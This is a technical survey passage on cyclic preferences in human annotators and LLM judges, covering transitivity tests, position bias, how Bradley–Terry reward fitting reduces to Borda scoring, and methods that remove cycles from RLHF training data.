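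A money pump may give someone with cyclic preferences a reason to change them without giving anyone else a reason to misreport them, even if the cycle is irrational. Similarly, a doctor who thinks a patient should stop smoking still records that the patient smokes.

One way to resist this conclusion is to deny that a cyclic report describes preferences at all. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we should interpret "preferred to" as transitive, like "longer than". Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, describes Paul Anand's reply, which compares preferences to matches between sports teams. A lower-ranked team may have the right players to beat the best one. Veit thinks no single theory of rationality can settle whether preferences must be transitive, because the answer depends on what a model is for. Transitivity is necessary for a model that assigns a utility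 to each option, but not for a record of comparisons. Similarly, a league whose teams beat one another in a circle needs a rule for awarding the title, but can adopt one without changing any scores.

The money-pump argument matters indirectly for preference data when a developer uses the data to train an agent that will act over many steps, because the developer then has good reason to make sure the agent doesn't trade in circles. But reversing any one of the three preferences would stop the basic pump, so the argument gives no reason to reverse one rather than another. The developer could also leave all three in the data and have the agent stick to its plans.

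When a single annotator's preferences form a cycle, the money pump is also a reason to ask them again. Once they see where their answers lead, they might change one, and the corrected answer would be better evidence of what they want. If they keep all three, the cycle is unlikely to be a mistake. In a Condorcet cycle, there may be no answer to correct, because every annotator's own ranking can already be transitive.

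## Telling real conflict from noise and bias

People and language models may answer differently when they compare the same two options again. A cycle in their answers can come from chance, from the way a question presents the options, or from something lasting in how they judge. A structural cycle is one that remains after an experimenter controls for sampling noise and presentation bias. Statistical tests can show what chance would produce, but they can't reveal a bias that affects every comparison, so the design of the experiment matters as much as the test.

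### Three standards for noisy choices

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. It rules out a cycle in the more frequent choices but allows the frequencies to vary in any other way.

When A usually beats B and B usually beats C, strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model meets this condition, as does every other model that gives each option one score and adds the same kind of independent noise to each score, so a violation rules out all of them.

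The general random utility model allows more than one ranking. Each choice follows a complete ranking drawn at random from a fixed mixture. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, which limits the shares P that a mixture can produce:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The same limit applies to voters with transitive rankings, whose three shares around a cycle add up to at most 200%. With three options, any shares that stay within this limit for every ordering of the options fit some mixture of transitive rankings.

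| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 90% | Passes | Passes | Fits |
| 70% | 80% | 60% | Passes | Fails | Fits |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Passes | Fails | Does not fit |
| 65% | 75% | 40% | Fails | Fails | Fits |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | Fails | Fails | Does not fit |

The fourth row is the running example. Every annotator has a transitive ranking, yet C beats A 60% of the time, so a mixture of transitive rankings can break weak stochastic transitivity. The third row satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, because the more frequent choices fit the ranking A, B, C, but no mixture of transitive rankings can produce its shares. Every ranking in the mixture would have to put A above B and B above C, so none could put C above A.

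The last row describes a person who compares three options by counting the criteria on which each one leads, and always gets the same cyclic result. Someone who picked one criterion at random each time would produce a mixture of rankings, so the mixture test can sometimes distinguish a person who switches between rankings from one whose rule is cyclic. With only three options, though, passing the test is weak evidence, because two-thirds of all possible combinations of shares pass.

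Researchers use the term "random utility" in two ways, which matters when comparing their results. Wasson and colleagues use it for any mixture of rankings, while Chawla and colleagues use it for a single set of scores with independent noise.

### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky ran the best-known search for cycles in individual choices, published as *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles:

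| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble appeared as a wheel with a shaded sector, which made small differences in the chance of winning hard to see. Tversky expected people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the table, but the better chance of winning when they were far apart. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

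Tversky screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight who seemed inclined to choose intransitively, and had them compare each pair of options 20 times. Most of the eight showed the predicted pattern, and he concluded that their choices violated weak stochastic transitivity. Because he selected the students this way, the result shows that such people exist but not how common they are.

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober challenged the conclusion. They pointed out that a violation of weak stochastic transitivity does not show that anyone had intransitive preferences, because a person's ranking might be transitive at every moment but change over time. A ranking of the five gambles can agree with up to four of the five links in Tversky's cycle, so a person who switches between such rankings could choose in line with each link 80% of the time.

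They reanalysed data from Tversky's study and more than 20 others, and found that many of the supposed violations were compatible with a mixture of transitive rankings. They also ran a new experiment in which 18 people compared updated versions of Tversky's gambles and two other sets, again 20 times per pair. The mixture model also fitted nearly all of these choices.

The reanalysis does not prove that the participants had transitive preferences. Someone who always used Tversky's rule but often misjudged the wheels could produce the same choice frequencies as someone whose interest in the prize varied between occasions. The reanalysis does show that cyclic choice frequencies are not enough to establish cyclic preferences, and the same is true for a language model that answers the same question many times.

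### Position bias in LLM judges

The order in which two options appear can decide a language model's answer, a problem the gamble experiments were less exposed to. To measure how much this contributes to cycles, Xu and colleagues asked two LLM judges to compare responses to 805 instructions, showed each pair in both orders, and averaged the results.

The rates of non-transitive verdicts that Xu and colleagues reported, up to 8% for GPT-4-Turbo and 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, include both cycles and sets in which the judge preferred A to B and B to C but rated A and C about equal. When they stopped treating near-even verdicts as ties, the rates fell to between 0.2% and 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and to 2% or less for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo's high rate therefore came mostly from ties. It tended to favour the response in a particular position regardless of content, so averaging its verdicts over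 both orders gave a result near 50%, which counted as a tie.

Position bias was also involved in most of the stronger judge's failures. When comparing three models of similar quality, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdict in both orders on all three pairs for 217 of the 805 instructions. Its preferences were non-transitive on only one of those 217, compared with 67 of the other 588. This comparison somewhat overstates the role of bias, because judges are more likely to change their verdicts when two responses are close in quality, and other causes of cycles would also have the most effect on close responses.

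Averaging verdicts over both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive verdicts by 17% to 44% compared with showing a single random order. Asking it to reason before deciding made it less sensitive to order but not more transitive. The number of instructions with fully consistent verdicts rose from 217 to 301, but the number with non-transitive verdicts also rose, from 68 to 153.

More recent judges still produce cycles. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had models compare long answers to questions and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates aren't directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues because Jahan and colleagues count only sets of three answers in which two of the verdicts already form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. Random verdicts would produce a cycle in half of those sets,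 compared with a quarter of all sets.

Jahan and colleagues checked for position bias separately and found that swapping the order of the answers changed each judge's accuracy by at most two percentage points. But accuracy can stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions, so this check does not show how many cycles would remain after a swap.

They also found that when GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice, it picked the longer answer in 248 of 419 cases. A preference for length is a bias, but it cannot cause a cycle on its own, because length puts answers in a transitive order. Removing every cycle from a judge's verdicts could therefore leave this bias untouched, or even strengthen it if the cycles arose because something else occasionally outweighed length.

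### Do more capable models have fewer cycles?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues claim that more capable models have more coherent preferences. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and found that a single set of scores described the answers of stronger models better than those of weaker ones. Two later studies tested this claim.

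Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles when models chose which questions to answer, which supports the claim. To see how much of this came from position bias, they repeated the analysis without the most biased models, those that would pick the same position at least 76% of the time when two tasks were equally attractive. Among the remaining 14 models, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation was only −0.43, which is too weak to rule out chance in such a small sample.

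The trend was less robust for professional tasks, such as work in finance or real estate. Among the 13 models without strong position bias on those tasks, the correlation was −0.25 and no longer statistically significant. One excluded model, Llama 3.3 70B, favoured whichever task came first by odds of 257 to 1. Models that reasoned before answering had much less position bias on average than the others. Some of the apparent growth in coherence may therefore come from newer models reading both options more carefully, not from a change in their preferences.

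Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a more demanding test. They took 100 outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair, balancing the order of the options. Against the same alternative, a coherent model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one.

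On average, only 59.5% of these seven-step sequences never moved in the wrong direction. The 16 model configurations ranged from 10.1% for a model without instruction training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Scores didn't rise steadily with size in the GPT-5.4 family:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
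| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the more desirable one about 97% of the time.

A failure on this test is usually much milder than a cycle. Suppose a model almost always prefers version 5 to version 4, but chooses version 4 over some alternative in 90% of trials and version 5 over the same alternative in only 85%. This violates strong stochastic transitivity but not weak stochastic transitivity. A cycle would appear only if the model chose version 4 over the alternative more than half the time and version 5 less than half the time. The sequences also rose overall, and a curve that never fell could account for 93% of their variation on average.

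The test can also be too lenient. Because the order of the options was balanced, a model that always picked the first one would choose every version exactly half the time, and this flat sequence would pass. Position bias could therefore help explain why some very small models did as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

The two sets of results are compatible, since more capable models may reverse their preferences less often even if how often they choose an option still doesn't track how desirable it is. Ajayi and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a model has one stable scale of value, but they do not show that cycles are as common as the failure rates they report suggest.

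Their failures also varied by subject. Among models with reasoning on, 89% of sequences about protecting life and species passed, but only 43% about religion and 39% about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training data on these subjects. General imprecision would not explain such large differences, but a steady increase may also be less reasonable to expect if more religious freedom or observance interacts with the fixed alternatives.

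### One noisy ranking or several?

A model trained on data that contain disagreements might switch between several rankings, each internally consistent. Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about this.

| | Chawla and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven open-weight models, some with reasoning | GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all without reasoning |
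| Options | 50 in each of four tasks | Seven moral violations in each of six sets |
| Prompts | Four wordings, both orders, random letters as labels | One wording, both orders, labels 1 and 2 |
| Data | Repeated answers | The probability of each label as the start of the answer |
| Tests | Strong stochastic transitivity, then predictions from one or several rankings | Weak stochastic transitivity, a stricter version, and exact fit to a mixture |

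Chawla and colleagues asked models which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. They estimated how large the violations of strong stochastic transitivity would be if the answers came from a single set of noisy scores. The actual violations were larger in nearly every combination of model and task.

The result held when each wording and order was analysed separately. But fixing the order doesn't remove position bias, because the same member of each pair always comes first. The pooled data are a better check for this bias because they weight both orders equally, so a uniform bias would largely cancel out. The pooled data also failed the test, so simple position bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

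Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five sets of scores, each with its own probability of deciding an answer. In most cases it predicted comparisons left out of the fitting at least as well as a single set of scores. The improvement was largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. They used six sets of violations and two orders, which gave 60 choice sets. Of these, 36 satisfied weak stochastic transitivity and so fitted a single ranking, but only 8 fitted one when every choice had to follow the ranking with at least 90% probability. Only 13 fitted any mixture of rankings, and the researchers found little evidence that the models were drawing on several transitive rankings.

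Much of the disagreement comes from the studies using different tests. Chawla and colleagues reject a model in which choices follow a single set of scores with uniform noise, whereas the 36 successes in the other study require only a ranking in which the higher option is chosen more than half the time. The shares in the second row of the first table (70%, 80% and 60%) would count against a single ranking under the first test and in favour of one under the second.

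Chawla and colleagues show that a mixture of several rankings often predicts choices better than a single ranking, which can be true even if neither fits exactly. Wasson and colleagues instead require a mixture to fit all 21 pairs in a set exactly. A model can fail this test without having a cycle. For example, a model that chooses A over B 99% of the time, B over C 98% and A over C 90% almost always follows the ranking A, B, C, but it fails because 0.99 + 0.98 − 0.90 is more than 1.

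Pooling is another likely reason. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to answers from all the wordings and orders together, so some of its rankings may reflect different prompts. In Wasson and colleagues' study, Gemini's choices fitted a mixture in none of its 12 choice sets, but they did when the sets were averaged. Averaging can produce a fit because it pulls the shares towards 50%. If one prompt gives shares of 100%, 100% and 50% for three pairs, and another gives 0%, 0% and 50%, neither fits a mixture, but their average of 50% for every pair does.

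Reasoning may also matter, because a model that reasons can take a different line of thought each time and settle on a different ranking. Wasson and colleagues measured the models' leanings before any reasoning. The simplest way to answer the question would be to run both analyses on the same models and check the inequality for mixtures within each wording, giving both orders equal weight.

Neither result shows that a model has stable values. In the study by Wasson and colleagues, reversing the order changed the ranking or where it broke down in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok judged a driver who deliberately ran over a squirrel to be the worst of seven people. With the order reversed, it judged the worst to be a man who cancelled a blind date when he saw the woman, and ranked the driver sixth worst.

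Several rankings do not necessarily mean that a model has several values, either. Chawla and colleagues also found multiple rankings for city populations, where there is a right answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest city in the United States, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The researchers call this structured confusion. A cycle involving Denver could recur every time the test is repeated and still be a mistake.

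The human data are easier to interpret. On the runaway-car dilemmas, one ranking accounted for 59% of people's choices and tended to favor children and pregnant women. Another accounted for 26% and tended to favor people of high status, such as doctors and executives. These rankings probably reflect different values, because they come from many people and concern a question without a factual answer.

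### A sequence of checks

A developer who finds a cycle can narrow down its cause in six steps. The order matters, because the later steps are hard to interpret if noise or bias is still present.

1. Repeat each comparison. If A really beats B 60% of the time, 20 trials will still show a tie or a lead for B about a quarter of the time, while 100 trials will do so only about 3% of the time. It also helps to retest a suspected cycle on new data. Fifty options contain 19,600 sets of three, so a search through all of them will find some cycles by luck.
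2. Swap the order. Show each pair equally often in both orders, and look at the two sets of results separately before averaging them. If the winner changes with the order, the judge has no clear preference on that pair.
3. Vary the labels and wording. A model may favour the letter A or respond to a phrase in the instructions. A cycle that appears under only one wording says little about the options.
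4. Split by annotator. This requires the same people to compare all three pairs. In the running example, it would reveal three groups with transitive rankings, and so a conflict between people. If single annotators still give cyclic answers, ask them again and show them the cycle.
5. Split by criterion. Ask separately which response is more accurate, kinder or clearer. If each criterion gives a transitive ranking and the cycle appears only in the overall verdict, the cause is probably the way the judge combines them. Some LLM judges' cycles survive even when the judge works through a checklist one item at a time.
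6. Test each part before pooling. If the choices fail only the strong condition, there is still a ranking, but a single score will misstate how strong some preferences are. If they fail the weak condition but fit a mixture, several transitive rankings could explain the cycle. If they fit no mixture and contain a clear cycle, either someone's own judgements are cyclic or the mix of people or conditions changed from pair to pair.

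When a question has a right answer, the developer should also compare the verdicts with the facts, because structured confusion can pass all six checks. Questions of value have no such answer to check against, so the best evidence of a real conflict is that people can explain each of the conflicting choices and still stand by them.

Having human annotators run every check on every prompt would cost too much, so a developer could use an LLM judge to find prompts where cycles seem likely and have people repeat the comparisons only for those. This is possible only if the developer has kept the original comparisons and a record of who made each one and the order in which the responses appeared. Filtering out cyclic data at the start would remove the cases that most need checking.

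## What fitting a single score does to a cycle

A cycle can pass every check in the previous section and still disappear when the developer fits a reward model. The model's scores cannot form a cycle, so the fitted ranking must contradict at least one of the majorities. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by Borda score, the average share of comparisons that each response wins.

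### Why the fit follows Borda scores

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for a single prompt. They assume that the developer knows the true share of annotators who prefer one response to the other in every pair, that any response can receive any score, and that both responses in a comparison come independently from the same pool.

Take responses y and z. Let P be the share of annotators who prefer y, and let q be the share the model predicts, which depends only on r(y) − r(z). Fitting minimises the average over all comparisons of

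−P ln q − (1 − P) ln(1 − q)

1. Raising r(y) slightly changes this penalty at the rate q − P. The penalty falls if the model predicts too few wins for y and rises if it predicts too many.
2. At the best fit, no change to r(y) alone can reduce the total penalty, so the errors q − P must cancel out across y's opponents. The average share of wins that the model predicts for y therefore equals y's actual average, which is its Borda score.
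3. Every response faces the same pool of opponents, and a higher score against a fixed pool always means a higher predicted average. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

The second step matters most for cycles, because the fit gets each response's average win rate right but can be wrong about every pair.

Developers often add a penalty on large scores. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that each response's actual average win rate then equals its predicted average win rate plus a fixed multiple of its score. Both terms rise with the score, so ranking responses by score still gives the Borda ranking.

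Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the second step to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on calculating tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Lester Ford in 1957. All four assumed that the results came from a Bradley–Terry model, which rules out any cycle except by chance. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) stated the link to Borda voting in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied it to RLHF in 2024, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a simpler version of their proof.

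### The running example

Suppose the developer compares each pair in the running example equally often. A wins 65% of its comparisons with B and 40% of those with C, so its Borda score is 0.525. B's score is 0.55 (from 35% and 75%), and C's is 0.425 (from 25% and 60%). B gets the highest reward, although 65% of annotators prefer A to B.

The best-fitting rewards are about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C. They imply these shares:

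| Pair | Annotators | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 48.3% |
| B over C | 75% | 58.3% |
| C over A | 60% | 43.3% |

The model understates every share around the cycle by the same 16.7 points because it has to match the averages. If it gives A too few wins against B, it must give A equally many extra wins against C to keep A's average right. The same goes for B and C, so all three errors are equal.

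Subtracting 16.7 points turns two of the three majorities into minorities, and the ranking becomes B, A, C. No annotator holds this ranking, whereas reversing only one majority would have left a ranking that one of the three groups holds.

The gap between B and A is small, but later training can magnify it. Halpern and colleagues note that, in the ideal case, training makes the probability of each response proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where β is larger when the developer lets the model drift further from its starting point. If the three responses start out equally likely, β = 10 gives B a probability of 65%, A 33% and C 2%. With β = 50, B's probability rises to 97%.

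### The part of a cycle that scores cannot express

Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, shows how to separate the part of the majority margins that a score can express from the part it can't. The method comes from electrical engineering, where it splits the current in a circuit into two components. With three options, the circular part of each link is a third of the sum of the margins around the cycle, and the rest of that link's margin is the score part.

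| Link | Margin | Circular part | Score part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.300 | 0.333 | −0.033 |
| B over C | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| C over A | 0.200 | 0.333 | −0.133 |

The score part sums to zero around the cycle, so differences between three numbers can reproduce it exactly: 0.033 for A, 0.067 for B and −0.100 for C. Each number is a third of the sum of that response's margins. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* defines the Borda score as this sum and shows that it picks the same winners as the usual points system. The circular part doesn't change the sum, because each response gains 0.333 on one link and loses 0.333 on another. A method that uses only each response's average therefore cannot detect the circular part.

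The split also measures how much the fit discards. The squared margins sum to 0.38, and the squares of the circular part sum to 0.333, or 88% of the total. The fitted Bradley–Terry model keeps almost exactly the score part, so its predictions are little better than coin flips. Compared with coin flips, they reduce the average penalty by only 12% as much as predicting the true shares would.

Preferences can have a circular part without forming a cycle. Someone who ranks the options A, B, C has margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and −1 for C over A. These add up to 1, so even this transitive ranking has a circular part of 0.333 on each link, but its score part outweighs it. Zwicker describes each vote as a cycle hidden by a mask, which here is the score part. When people's rankings are combined, a cycle appears if the masks cancel more than the hidden cycles do. In the running example,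 the circular parts of all three groups run in the same direction, so their average is as large as transitive rankings can make it, while the score parts mostly cancel.

HodgeRank, a method that Xiaoye Jiang and colleagues published in 2011, extends this kind of split to many options, even when some comparisons are missing. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves a similar result for responses represented as points in a continuous space. Under its assumptions, any pattern of preferences splits in exactly one way into a transitive part and a cyclic part that averages to zero for every response.

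### Which pairs people compared

The proof requires every response to face the same pool of opponents. If some pairs are missing, the same population can produce a different ranking:

| Pairs compared | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A |
| C–A and A–B | C, A, B |
| All three, equally often | B, A, C |

In the third row, annotators compare only A with B and C with A. The model learns that A beats B and C beats A, so it ranks C first, although 75% of the same annotators would prefer B to C. With only two pairs, the scores can match both shares exactly, so the fit doesn't reveal the problem.

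*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) illustrates how sensitive RLHF is to its data, using three types of annotator with the same rankings as the groups in the running example. If the data leave out comparisons between A and C, the fitted reward favours A. Leaving out a different pair can make it favour B or C instead.

Much smaller imbalances can also change the winner. A overtakes B once annotators compare the two about 117 times for every 100 comparisons of each of the other pairs. A developer might create such an imbalance without thinking about it, for example by collecting extra labels on the two responses that seemed best.

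If the developer samples responses independently but some more often than others, a weighted form of the result still holds. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) writes the Borda score as a response's average share of wins, with each opponent weighted by how often it is sampled. A response can therefore rise in the ranking because the developer starts sampling more of the opponents it beats.

### Near-duplicate responses

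Language models make this kind of imbalance likely, because they often produce many versions of one answer. Suppose the pool contains exact paraphrases, and annotators split evenly between two versions of the same response. These are the Borda scores when every pair is equally common:

| Pool | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 0.525 | 0.550 | 0.425 | B |
| Two versions of B | 0.567 | 0.533 | 0.367 | A |
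| Four versions of A | 0.510 | 0.430 | 0.530 | C |

Each person's preferences are the same in every row. Adding a second version of B helps A, because A beats both versions. Having four versions of A helps C, because C beats all four.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a near-duplicate of an existing response can substantially change the rewards that standard reward fitting produces. They also tested this on language models' answers to a single prompt, with language models as annotators. Adding near-duplicates changed the standard reward model significantly more than one fitted by their alternative method.

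Their method gives less weight to responses in crowded regions. It treats all possible responses as points in a space and weights each actual response by the share of the space that lies closest to it. Two paraphrases of B then share roughly the weight that one version would have had. But the developer has to choose how to measure distance between responses, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only for the chosen measure. Two answers about an estranged parent might use nearly the same words and differ only in whether they recommend making contact. A measure based on wording would treat them as duplicates, even though that recommendation might be the main thing annotators disagree about.

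The weighting makes the outcome depend less on chance in sampling, and the model chooses B more reliably, but the weighting does not restore the circular part of the preferences.

### Taking the majority's label first

Some developers ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems have done this, treating the size of the majority as noise. This changes the aggregation rule to Copeland's, which scores a response by the share of opponents it beats rather than by its average share of wins.

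Copeland's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, while Borda scoring may not. In the earlier example, where 60% of people rank the options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the Condorcet winner is A. Fitting majority labels puts A first, but fitting the full shares puts B first.

In the running example, each response beats one opponent and loses to the other. Majority labels therefore give all three the same reward, and training would leave their relative probabilities as they were in the original model. Equal rewards avoid overruling any majority by accident, but they also treat a 60–40 majority the same as a 75–25 one.

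The difference between the two rules helps explain an apparent conflict in the literature. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) compares training reward models to computing Copeland winners. That comparison fits training on majority labels, but not on the full shares. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, start from the finding that RLHF can fail to choose a Condorcet winner, and argue that it succeeds under mild assumptions. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, summarise the key assumption as one evaluator for each comparison. If each pair has only one label, its share is either 0% or 100%, so Borda and Copeland scores agree. But that label may not match the population's majority. In the running example, a randomly chosen annotator would contradict the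 majority on A and B 35% of the time.

### When responses cannot have separate scores

The results so far assume that each response can have its own score. A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, so it gives two responses with the same features the same score. Dong and colleagues show that the choice of features affects which cycles the model encounters.

In the example, three responses form a cycle, each preferred to the next by two-thirds of annotators. With only one feature, the first and third responses look identical, so the model predicts an even split between them, although only a third of annotators prefer the first. Adding a second feature distinguishes all three responses, but no set of scores can fit the annotators' preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds around a cycle must add up to zero, and here they add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.1.

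Dong and colleagues prove that the gap between a reward model's average penalty and the lowest possible one always splits into two parts. "Embedding loss" comes from features that fail to distinguish responses, and "agreement cost" comes from fitting one score to preferences that no score can match. Richer features reduce the embedding loss but can expose more cycles and so increase the agreement cost. A similar result holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO implies a score for each response, so it cannot represent a cycle either.

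The tests used synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human comparisons of chatbot answers. As the representation grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their sum was often lowest at an intermediate size.

The last finding is weak evidence that less detailed features are better. A larger representation that keeps every distinction in a smaller one can reproduce all of the smaller one's scores, so its lowest possible total cannot be higher. If an intermediate level of detail gives the best result, the cause must be restrictions on the scores or imperfect fitting. Coarser features can hide a cycle, but only by leaving out a difference that annotators noticed.

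The split is more useful for diagnosis. A high embedding loss means better features could help. If the loss comes from cycles instead, better features cannot remove it, and the developer has to decide what the system should do when the majorities conflict.

### The case for Borda

A reasonable defence of Borda scoring is that it favours responses that do fairly well against all the others over those with strong support from a narrower group. In the running example, only 25% of annotators rank B last, compared with 35% for A and 40% for C. Someone who wants a single answer that few people will dislike could choose B deliberately.

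It also preserves unanimous preferences when the scores are unconstrained. Suppose every annotator has a transitive ranking and prefers A to B. Anyone who prefers B to some third response must also prefer A to it, so A does at least as well as B against every other response. A also beats B, so its Borda score is higher.

Choosing the Borda winner can also be defended on average benefit. *Distortion of AI Alignment* assumes that annotators are more likely to pick the better response when it is much better for them. Suppose each annotator's benefit from a response lies between 0 and 1, and an annotator comparing a response worth 1 with one worth 0 picks the better one 73% of the time. The paper's bound then guarantees that the Borda winner provides at least 85% of the highest possible average benefit. If the annotator would pick the better one more than 99% of the time, the guarantee falls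 to about 16%, because near-certain choices give less information about how much people care.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* reaches a more optimistic conclusion, finding that RLHF can come close to the best possible average usefulness if the responses in the training data are distributed like the model's own outputs before RLHF. When the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

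These results are about averages, and an average can be high even when one group is served badly. The averages are also uncertain. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited comparisons, no algorithm can reliably recover the average of the annotators' own rewards. Halpern and colleagues also report the criticism that broad acceptability can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. If someone asks how to approach an estranged parent, the least objectionable answer might be one that gives no advice.

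The guarantee of unanimity can also fail in real reward models. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward computed as a weighted sum of fixed features cannot implement Borda's rule. Halpern and colleagues explain how such a model can rank B above A when every annotator prefers A. The model uses the same weights for all comparisons, so the weights that best fit the other pairs may get this one wrong. Later work found the same failure in more flexible reward models.

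### Did anyone choose the rule?

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that training on preferences is never neutral between values, because every training objective implies a rule for making collective decisions. Critics of RLHF sometimes make the stronger claim that it imposes one aggregation rule that nobody chose.

The broader claim is correct, but it applies to any method that turns conflicting preferences into a single ranking, not just Bradley–Terry. Every such method needs some rule for resolving the conflicts, and Arrow's theorem shows that no rule is perfect. A developer who knows about the link to Borda can also adopt Borda's rule on purpose, for the reasons above.

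The claim that RLHF imposes *one* rule is less accurate, because a developer can make A, B or C win in the running example without changing anyone's preferences. The winner depends on which pairs annotators compare and how many paraphrases the pool contains. Keeping only majority labels produces a three-way tie. Borda's rule describes an ideal case, and decisions about collecting and cleaning data determine how far a real system departs from it. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) similarly argues that differences between elections and RLHF may affect how results about voting apply. In an election, the candidates are known in advance and every voter can rank them, whereas a reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen.

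This strengthens the complaint that nobody chose the rule. A developer might defend Borda scoring as a fair compromise, but a ranking that depends on how often a language model happened to paraphrase itself would be hard to defend. The people who set the sampling rate may not know that it affects whose preferences prevail.

The choice of rule matters most when majorities form a cycle or come close to one. It matters less for questions with a right answer, where the annotators' values may not conflict. If one response beats every other by a wide margin, Borda and Copeland will usually agree on the winner. When annotators have compared all three pairs in a set of three responses, a developer can look for cycles and near-cycles by comparing the observed shares with the fitted ones. A large error in the same direction on every link, like the 16.7 points in the running example, shows that the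 scores have left out a cycle.

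## Methods that delete cycles from training data

Fitting a single score overrules some of the preferences in a cycle without anyone deciding which. Some developers remove cycles before fitting a score, so that the remaining comparisons fit a ranking. Three published methods search for cycles in the verdicts of LLM judges and delete comparisons until no cycles remain. A fourth uses filters that remove cycles without searching for them.

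### Removing as few verdicts as possible

*Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces GED, an early example of these methods, which combines the votes of several small judges. Each judge compares every pair of candidate responses. GED adds up the votes on each pair and draws an arrow from the winner to the loser, weighted by the size of the lead. It then tries to break every cycle by removing arrows with the smallest possible total weight. A response ranks higher if more of the others can be reached from it along the remaining arrows. The top response becomes the answer or a training example for another model.

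Hu and colleagues tested this on ten answers by Qwen2-72B to each question in five benchmarks. Answers picked at random scored 51.3 on average. Answers picked by three small judges scored 54.9 with the cycles left in and 56.1 with the cycles removed, so about three-quarters of the gain over random picking came from combining judges and the rest came from deleting cycles.

They also trained Llama-2-7B on responses that GED had selected. A reward model scored the trained model's answers at an average of 67.2 for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 66.1 after training on randomly chosen responses and 66.7 after training on the longest ones. They did not train a version on responses selected without deleting the cycles, so we can't tell from these scores what the deletion contributed.

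*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes cycles during training. The model being trained writes several responses to a prompt, and a judge compares every pair. The paper's method, TCR, also tries to cut as little as possible, but it counts every verdict equally. A response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

Training with TCR on 1,000 prompts raised Qwen3-14B's score from 49.1 to 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with GPT-4.1 judging the responses. Training with plain win rates as the reward, which leaves the cycles in, raised it to 51.6.

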